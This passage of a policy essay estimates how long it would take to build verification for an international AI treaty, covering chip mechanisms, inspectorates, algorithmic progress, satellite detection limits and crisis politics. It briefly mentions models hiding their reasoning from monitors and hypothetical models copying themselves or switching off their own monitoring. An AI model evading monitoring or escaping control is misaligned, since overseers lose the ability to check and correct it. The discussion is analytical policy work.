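The estimate of several months would most weaken the argument for starting early, but Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of deploying a complete scheme based on network devices at scale are still open questions. Scher and Thiergart expect that mass-producing equipment to measure chips' power use and communications will take months to years, though it probably needs no major new technology.

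Petrie and Aarne had hoped FlexHEGs would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. A two-to-four-year project that began in December 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2030, after companies had built many of those data centres.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Legacy chips are AI chips made before a verification feature was introduced. If total computing capacity grows by a factor of *g* a year, every new chip carries the feature and owners retire nothing, legacy chips make up this share of capacity after *t* years:

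legacy share = 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>

The 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson found includes a surge in 2023. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. Li's figure of 2.6-fold in one year is close to this. The last column below shows what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

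| Years after every new chip has the feature | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3.3 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% | 44% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.8% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 13% |

If capacity keeps growing at the current rate, legacy chips would make up 8 per cent of it after 2.7 years and 3 per cent after 3.9 years, the range Petrie and Aarne allow for replacement. They doubt that such growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A slowdown in AI construction would lengthen this part of the lead time. So would a treaty that stopped chip production, because no new chips would arrive to replace the old ones.

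Even a small share of legacy chips can provide a great deal of computing. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If every chip made after that month had carried the feature, legacy chips would make up 6.4 per cent of the stock three years later but still provide 15 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eight days, at the speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes for an H100.

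Owners keep using older chips after better ones appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* shows that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have largely displaced the H100 in sales, but chips already sold can keep working for years. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet as newer ones arrive (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*).

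Delay also leaves inspectors with far more old hardware to guard. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a feature that arrives a year later leaves 37.5 million H100-equivalents of legacy capacity instead of 15 million, and a two-year delay leaves about 94 million. Once the feature arrives, the legacy share of total capacity falls as quickly as it would have without the delay.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that every new chip has the feature. If a fifth of new capacity came from chips without it, perhaps because one country's manufacturers refused to take part, a quarter of all capacity would still lack the feature after three years, and the proportion would never fall below a fifth.

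Devices that attach to existing chips avoid the wait for replacement chips, but someone has to install them. Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier chips, which would fill 2.5 million servers at eight chips each. If a team could fit devices to ten servers a day, 1,000 teams would need 250 working days, and 5,000 teams would need 50. Adding teams would therefore speed up installation in principle, but if each team had to include an inspector from a rival state, the supply of inspectors might limit the number of teams.

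### Setting up an inspectorate

Past agencies took very different lengths of time to begin work.

| Body | Agreement | Start of operations |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Statute approved in October 1956 and in force in July 1957 | First inspection in 1962 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Convention signed in January 1993 and in force in April 1997 | First inspections in June 1997 |
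| Monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty | Treaty signed in September 1996 and still not in force | More than 300 of 337 planned facilities certified by the early 2020s |
| US On-Site Inspection Agency | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles signed in December 1987 and in force in June 1988 | First inspections in July 1988 |

These intervals reflect more than training time. Many states were reluctant to accept inspections in the IAEA's early years, and the test-ban network needed sensitive instruments in some of the most remote parts of the world. The OPCW's inspectors started work within weeks of the convention taking effect because a preparatory commission had spent the previous four years recruiting staff and writing procedures. So states can build an inspectorate while they wait for ratification.

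The On-Site Inspection Agency is the best evidence that governments can move quickly. The United States created it in January 1988 to carry out inspections under the INF Treaty and had inspectors in the Soviet Union less than six months later. Anthropic has drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same treaty. In a passage quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company says the infrastructure and trust behind regimes like this one took decades to build. Both can be right, because the agency took only months to set up but drew on officers who already knew Soviet weapons and spoke Russian, and on about twenty years of arms control negotiations between the two governments.

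An AI agency would have no such reserve of experts. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years' service, so it already loses experienced people. An AI agency could avoid that rule, but it would struggle to match the companies' salaries.

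Training is the shorter part, since the introductory course for new IAEA inspectors lasts about three months. Finding enough people is the larger problem, because a hundred data centres might need 3,000 resident inspectors, roughly ten times as many as the IAEA sends into the field. Under MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring of the largest sites would begin on the first day, which is realistic only if somebody has already recruited the monitors.

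Some institutional work could begin without a treaty. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) judged how soon 24 of the IAEA's tools could have AI equivalents. One of the most promising equivalents is a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, which independent researchers could create in the short term without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports would depend on AI companies' cooperation. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre rank low because only a formal body with legal powers could demand them.

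### What a government could do in months

A determined government could shorten several steps at once. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated US project for verification, with a defence contract to bring in Nvidia's expertise. Nvidia's help would matter because engineers at other organisations have to work out how its chips behave from the outside. IFP recommends a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists that would share test hardware, noting that no existing organisation is responsible for having verification technology ready if governments need it soon.

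The cost of hardware seriously delays small teams. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes tens of millions. These are large sums for a charity or university, but a government could easily cover them and remove this delay almost immediately.

Engineers can also avoid some factory time. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop of about 40 specialists in Berkeley, small demonstrations can use parts already on sale and still resemble what a treaty would need. A network tap could use a programmable network card, which is easier to experiment with, or an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), which is more secure.

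Two projects are past the design stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s to re-run declared work, using network taps, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

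A minimal version within months is therefore plausible, especially for a few large sites whose owners cooperate. But verifying a rival's data centres is much harder than verifying one rack in a friendly laboratory. IFP expects a fully verifiable data centre to require a series of pilot projects, with intelligence agencies trying to evade each version. A government in a hurry could order thousands of devices before this testing finished, and accept that it might have to throw them away. Ordering early would cost more but save some time, though it would not help if the agencies found a flaw in the basic method.

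### What AI can speed up

AI systems already do much of the kind of work that verification research needs. IFP reports that the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. It also describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent.

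| Step | What AI could shorten | What it could not easily shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Code, simulations, data analysis and circuit designs | Getting access to chips and to manufacturers' secrets |
| Adversarial testing | Searching software for flaws and inventing disguises for training | Physical attacks on real devices and long trials in working data centres |
| Manufacture | Finding faults before production | The months that advanced chips spend in the factory |
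| Installation | Planning and record-keeping | Fitting devices and replacing chips |
| Institution-building | Drafting procedures, training staff and analysing reports | Appointing an agency and giving it legal powers |
| Mutual acceptance | Producing evidence that experts can check | Persuading a rival to rely on it |

Suppose that, in the earlier example, AI makes the design decisions and all the divisible work ten times faster but does not shorten the 14 months of hardware and installation. Five teams would then need about 17 months instead of 42, and 20 teams would need 15 instead of 24. The shortage of researchers would largely cease to cause delay. Even infinitely fast AI would not shorten those 14 months unless it led engineers to a method that needed less new hardware. Such a method might, for example, extract more information from simple power meters that factories already make.

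Governments that already had test hardware and contracts with manufacturers would also gain the most. A government without them could have a finished design within weeks and still wait months for hardware to test it on.

The time needed to build trust between rivals is the hardest to estimate. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American AI's assurance that an American device was safe, and vice versa. AI could help by writing mathematical proofs that a design has certain properties, and each state could check those proofs with its own software. But the proofs would cover only the design, so the two states would still have to confirm that the manufactured device matched it.

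People can start building this trust before a treaty exists. The Berkeley participants found that mainland China had essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification. By November 2026, Shih and colleagues were discussing how China and the United States could do such research in ways that both would trust. They think finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will also require discussions with public authorities. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to recommend preparing the technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. It also proposes an exchange between verification experts. Such an exchange would let each country's specialists examine a device while its designers can still change it.

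## How AI progress changes the task while verification is being built

Verification tools that take three years to build will have to check the AI that exists three years from now. By then, developers will probably need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, and they may be able to spread those chips over more buildings. Both changes would give inspectors more to watch, so delay makes verification harder.

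### Fewer chips for the same capability

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. The name is slightly misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If training becomes more efficient by a factor of *g* a year, a model that takes *N*<sub>0</sub> chips to train today will take this many after *t* years:

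*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub>/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>

A treaty with a fixed compute threshold would therefore permit more capable models every year. To keep covering the same models, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years if efficiency tripled annually, or to about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> if it rose sixfold annually. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. With sixfold annual gains, a model that needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need only 10<sup>24</sup> within four years. Each reduction in the limit also covers more companies and laboratories, which makes enforcement more expensive.

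Restricting the cables between chips would become less effective too. A slow outside connection stops a group of 128 chips from joining a large training run, but each group could do more by itself every year. If the gains were threefold each year, inspectors would have to cut the groups to about 43 chips after one year and 14 after two to rule out the same models.

### Many sites working as one

Decentralised training, also called distributed training, spreads a single training run over several sites. Large data centres benefit from fast connections between chips, but training methods that need less communication make it easier to use several smaller sites.

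Scher and Thiergart expect that, without a treaty, large runs would mostly take place in a few big data centres. A state breaking a treaty would have a reason to spread the work out, perhaps over sites with 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

The number of data centres a verifier would have to check rises quickly as the minimum size falls. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, in figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Most of them contain no AI chips, but a verifier would have to confirm that.

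### Why hidden capacity is the first problem to become unmanageable

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the verifier's work into three tasks.

| Task | When it succeeds | What happens as a violation needs fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from control | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Costs rise, but inspectors can still monitor each chip |
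| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Every new AI chip that could contribute to a violation goes to a monitored facility | Chip tracking still works, though small secret factories may eventually become possible |
| Detecting hidden capacity | Inspectors find every existing facility above the threshold | Searches fail once the facilities are small enough |

A policy's enforcement breaking point is the compute threshold at which the policy stops being effective. For satellite searches, the breaking point is a facility of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Tracking chips from the factory has no clear breaking point, because a record of each chip is useful no matter how many chips a violation requires.

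Hidden capacity is different because the verifier has to find undeclared chips. A smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer public records. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A small enough secret chip factory would also be hard to find, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip factories to remain larger and more visible than the data centres inspectors would already be looking for.

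Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house just 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Nobody can trace the owners of perhaps a million chips, and that number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The three tasks also affect one another. If the parties tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Until then, each year of untracked sales adds to the stock of chips they would have to search for. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not recommend focusing research on detecting hidden capacity, because progress on it may be harder than on the other two.

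### How soon a violation could fall below the detection limit

Suppose that a violation needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, all at one site, and that satellites reliably find sites above 10,000. The time until the violation needs fewer than 10,000 is:

*t* = ln(100,000/10,000) / ln *g*

The answer depends on *g*, and published estimates of it vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates efficiency gains of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold once all stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It describes the threefold figure used in some earlier analyses as overly conservative.

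| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a violation needs under 10,000 H100-equivalents | Years until it needs under 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fiftyfold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

At a threefold or faster rate of progress, the violation would become too small for satellites to detect before new verification chips could, by most estimates, fill the world's data centres.

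Some evidence supports the slow end of the table. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations and left out the companies' unpublished methods and the later stages of training.

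Some improvements help more in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 28 times at 10<sup>17</sup>, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Estimates based on the largest models may therefore exaggerate how quickly small clusters become dangerous.

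The calculation rests on several other assumptions, and some of them probably make the wait look too long:

- The dangerous level of capability stays fixed. Better defences, for example against biological attacks, could raise it. If weaker models turned out to be dangerous too, it would fall.
- The violator has the best available methods and data. A state without them would need more chips.
- The run takes as long as it does today. A violator willing to take twice as long would need half as many chips.
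- The satellite limit stays at 10,000 H100-equivalents. The limit really depends on power, so it rises as chips do more computing per watt. If that improved by 40 per cent a year, the wait would fall from 2.1 years to 1.6 at threefold gains, and from 1.3 to 1.1 at sixfold.
- The chips are all at one site. If a violator could divide the work equally among eleven sites without losing efficiency, each site would already be below the limit.

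The satellite limit comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially with help from informants. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state might be able to hide a facility above the limit, though hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult.

The figure of 100,000 chips may also be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had assumed much higher figures. At the chip speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, about 13,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. With threefold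 annual gains, the number of chips needed would fall below 10,000 in about three months.

A state that wanted to copy those models would also need Anthropic's methods, or enough computing power to rediscover them through experiments, so 13,000 chips might be too few. The disclosure is still a problem for treaties with high limits, because a ban on training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which inspectors could probably verify at declared sites today, would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

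### How much faster AI research has become

The table uses constant rates, but efficiency gains may be accelerating because AI now does much of the research. The independent evaluator METR examined this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

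The earlier period in this comparison ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Progress was already fast then. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

If capabilities keep improving at double the earlier rate, engineers on a three-year verification project will have to cope with what would previously have been six years of progress. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, which would mean 3.3 to 8.7 years of progress. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot determine the true figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative,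 according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that the estimate implies algorithmic efficiency is growing two to three times as fast as before. Capabilities depend on both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it, so if better efficiency alone has doubled the overall pace, its growth rate must have more than doubled. Doubling that rate would turn a threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one and cut the wait in the example from 2.1 years to about 1.0. Tripling it would cut the wait to about 0.7 years.

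OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI measured the loss on material from its own codebase. Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that capabilities are growing seven times as fast.

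It is still unclear how quickly a secret project would advance. Its researchers might not have access to the best AI systems, and a treaty that restricted AI research could slow algorithmic progress for everybody. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such restrictions would help. Companies can also slow down voluntarily, as Anthropic did in late November when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. At threefold gains a year, however, the number of chips needed for a violation falls by about 12 per cent in six weeks.

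### Tests of models are becoming harder to trust

Some agreements would depend on testing models as well as counting chips. A treaty might, for example, allow any model that passes agreed safety tests. Scher and Thiergart explain that a verifier would have to know that the operator had supplied the right model, that the test leaked no secrets and that it measured the relevant property. Secure hardware could help with the first two, but the third depends on a science of evaluation that they describe as in its early stages.

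The science of monitoring AI systems is having trouble keeping up with AI progress. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. When UK AISI researchers tested frontier models before their release, they found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

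An inspector could therefore run an approved test on the right model and still draw the wrong conclusion. Limits on chips and computing avoid this problem because they do not depend on how a model behaves. But algorithmic progress makes those limits a poorer guide to danger, which gives governments more reason to want tests. Inspectors who use AI agents to search a company's records could also be misled, since they would have to trust the agents' reports.

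### A possible weakness in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithm and left out the methods used. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and wrote that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

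The statement does not mention AI treaties, so any connection with verification is an inference. Several verification mechanisms rely on cryptography, including location checks, which depend on each chip's secret key. If the newly found weaknesses affected the method behind that key, an attacker might fake a chip's location without opening the chip. Confidential computing could have a similar problem, because it relies on a chip's keys to confirm which programs the chip ran.

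Engineers could reduce the risk by using the newer standards and designing devices whose cryptography they can replace. This is easier before the devices enter production. If the cryptographic method is built permanently into a chip's circuits, the owner might have to replace the chip. A security update that rivals can install remotely would need both states' approval.

### Whether tools built now will suit later AI

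Rapid change could also be a reason to wait. Nobody knows what the most dangerous AI will look like in three years, so governments might pay for tools that monitor the wrong activity. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring may have to shift from pretraining to later stages of training or to the use of finished models.

A recent disagreement between two companies shows how this could happen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

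Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904. Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. If governments had built a verification system around loss before reinforcement learning became important, inspectors could have confirmed full compliance while models became much more capable.

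The usual reply is that some tools depend on fewer assumptions about AI than others.

| Tool | What has to remain true | What would make it much less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Records that track each AI chip | Dangerous AI needs specialised chips | Training that works well on consumer hardware |
| Secure processors with rules that inspectors can update | The same, and the processors remain secure | Consumer hardware, or an attack on the processors |
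| Restricted cables | Dangerous training needs fast links between many chips | Better decentralised training, or dangerous runs on very few chips |
| Programs that recognise training from power use | Inspectors can tell forbidden work from permitted work by its power use | Danger that comes mainly from running finished models |
| Inference-only chips | Training needs operations that the chips lack | New training methods that avoid those operations |
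| Limits on pretraining loss | Loss is a good guide to capability | Large gains from later training |

Chip records need the fewest assumptions. They would be useful whether a treaty limited pretraining, reinforcement learning or the running of finished models, because all three use the same hardware. They also work with a high or low compute threshold. A secure processor is similarly flexible if both states can agree on new rules for it, but reaching agreement could slow each update.

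Even chip records could become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, and they expect low-bandwidth training to make such hardware easier to use. Consumer chips are far too numerous to track individually. If a violation became possible on a modest number of them, the records would still cover the most powerful clusters but could no longer rule out a violation elsewhere.

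The objection is therefore strongest against devices designed for one kind of training, especially chips that would take years to replace. It is weaker against sensors whose readings inspectors can reinterpret. If reinforcement learning produces an unfamiliar pattern of power use, researchers can retrain the program that analyses the readings and keep the same meters. But if someone learns to train on an inference-only chip, that chip would have to be removed from the data centre.

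## Acute risk events: whether a crisis brings will, and whether it leaves time

The case for starting early assumes that governments may pay for verification only once the risk is acute, and that too little time may then remain. Both premises are forecasts about a kind of AI crisis that nobody has yet seen, so the evidence has to come from other disasters and the history of arms control.

### What counts as an acute risk event

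An acute risk event is a catastrophe, near miss or striking discovery that makes severe AI risk seem immediate to governments. A laboratory result can have this effect without harming anybody, and even an accident that does real harm may not have it.

| Kind of event | Hypothetical example | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Terrorists use an AI system to design and release a pathogen | How much the AI contributed |
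| Near miss | Operators regain control of an AI system that had begun copying itself | Whether the safeguards failed or worked |
| Alarming test result | Researchers find that a model can switch off its own monitoring | Whether it would happen outside the laboratory |
| Incident of disputed cause | Financial markets freeze while AI systems are doing much of the trading | Whether AI had anything to do with it |

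The technology outages of November 2026 resemble the last row. They drew attention to AI, but the Associated Press reported that officials had no evidence linking them to one another or to an attack. On that evidence, they do not qualify as acute risk events, because they gave governments reason to worry about fragile computer systems but no new reason to think that severe harm from AI was close.

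The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found are harder to classify. The companies saw no immediate threat, but the discovery could become an acute risk event if governments conclude that the next discovery may be worse. The decline in monitorability that UK AISI reported is also alarming, but it is a trend rather than a single event, so no government has to respond to it at any particular time.

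If an event counts as acute only when governments take it seriously, then it is circular to say that acute events bring some political will. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, avoids this by defining a *potential* focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests that harm could follow, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. Researchers can measure how much attention the event attracted only afterwards. A secret test result would not meet this definition, even if it alarmed a president.

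### Will, blame, secrecy or a faster race

In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues think severe threats can motivate deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. They cite the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

A shock can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States began a huge scientific and technical effort to close what it saw as gaps in its abilities (Davis and Nacht, 2018, *Strategic Latency*). An AI event could easily have the same effect, because evidence that a system is dangerous is often evidence that it is powerful. If a Chinese model broke into American military networks, officials in Washington might put building a better model ahead of negotiating a treaty.

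Governments may also respond to a crisis by blaming each other. Covid-19 harmed every country, with estimates of excess deaths ranging from about 19 million to 36 million, but governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, treats the pandemic as a warning that even a global disaster may produce little lasting cooperation. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* attributes part of the problem to misinformation and political polarisation, which made it harder to use the pandemic to argue for change.

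Governments and companies may also hide what happened. The Soviet authorities said nothing publicly about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. An AI accident might leave nothing for neighbouring countries to measure. Chatham House points out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and a company that found an alarming ability in its model would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

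Near misses are especially easy to interpret as good news. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, the industry argued that its layered safety systems had worked. This was plausible because the accident had killed nobody and done no visible damage. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 covered Alaskan wildlife in oil, and public anger ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over regulating oil spill cleanups, according to Birkland's book *After Disaster*. An AI near miss without victims or pictures might therefore lead to less change than a smaller accident that had them.

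### How long attention lasts

The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment. A policy window opens when someone can join all three. A disaster can make a problem urgent, but somebody still has to supply a policy. Early research on verification would give governments a usable policy before the window opens.

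The American response to the September 11 attacks shows how much governments rely on existing ideas. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, and Birkland notes that many, perhaps most, of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Specialists had also been discussing most of the aviation security measures that followed. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later, so the government adopted existing proposals before it had fully established what had gone wrong.

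This supports early work on verification, but governments will also have other options after an AI disaster. They could tighten export controls or regulate their own companies without a rival's agreement. Birkland found something similar in the response to American school shootings. People blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress mainly passed the measures within its powers, such as harsher penalties and money for school security.

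Estimates of how long a window lasts depend on whose attention one measures:

- **Internet searches:** the biggest news stories of 2018 held people's interest for an average of seven days, according to a study of Google data that PRSA, an American public relations association, summarised.
- **Wikipedia:** *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) examined page views for earthquakes, air accidents, terrorist attacks and other events. Attention first fell quickly, by a constant proportion per unit of time, and then more and more slowly.
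- **Policy agendas:** Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, though he says that some fade much sooner and others last longer.

A treaty needs the attention of ministers and officials, who can keep working on a problem long after most people have stopped searching for it. But two years is the period in which Birkland looked for effects, not a measurement of how long windows of opportunity stay open. He also writes that advocates know they have only a very short time.

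### The argument that AI governance needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore. In the deadlock they describe, the United States has little reason to accept limits from abroad because it can regulate its own companies, and Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Companies also have far more money and technical staff than the agencies that might regulate them.

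A crisis could break this deadlock because leaders would have to decide quickly, and people who normally block agreements would find it harder to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they accept that past ones "have not reliably produced good governance". They compare three:

| Crisis | What helped or hindered cooperation | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | All major economies suffered in similar ways, and central banks and regulators already existed | New banking rules and the Financial Stability Board |
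| WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked more than 200,000 computers in a day | Experts shared information quickly, but no international body had responsibility | Very little, though Britain reformed its own response to cyberattacks |
| Covid-19 | Governments disputed the cause, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice | Little that would help with a similar threat |

Chatham House concludes from these cases that lasting reform is most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. Many AI disasters would fail to meet at least one of these conditions. An attack on one country using another country's model would not harm all major powers equally, and the AI industry's experts already disagree publicly about the risks.

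The financial crisis is the most encouraging example, but it is a weak guide to an AI treaty because banking regulators did not have to inspect a military rival's secret facilities. Wilkinson and colleagues also chose cases that differed in scale and in how governments responded. Comparing such cases helps explain success and failure but cannot show how often crises lead to success.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, wanted governments to start building an international AI agency at United Nations meetings in Geneva that July. Chatham House takes a different view of timing, but it too recommends preparing early by drafting treaties and investing in the technologies that AI rules would need. Its example is an agreement to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. When states were ready to adopt it in 2016, they could move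 quickly because a full draft had existed for years.

### Seven attempts at an agreement

The history of arms control and nuclear safety offers closer comparisons, because it includes rival states that wanted to check on one another.

| Attempt | Did a crisis come first? | Was verification ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 | Yes, the atomic bombings ten months earlier | No | No agreement |
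| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes, the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier | Not for underground tests | A ban on all other nuclear tests |
| Convention on notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | Yes, Chernobyl five months earlier | It needed very little | A duty to report accidents, without inspections |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No single event | Partly | A ban on a class of missiles, with inspections |
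| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Partly, Iraqi attacks during the 1980s | Largely | A ban with inspections |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | No single event | Largely | A full ban that is still not in force |
| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001 | No, anthrax attacks came after the talks had failed | Governments disagreed | No agreement |

### The missile crisis and the test ban

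The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in 1955. In 1958 experts from both sides met for two months in Geneva to discuss how to detect cheating. They designed a network of 160 to 170 land-based monitoring posts and about ten ships, according to *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (Baker, Hart and Doherty, 1983). At about 30 people per post, the network would have needed roughly 5,000 staff. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then suspended testing for nearly three years, but could not agree on inspections.

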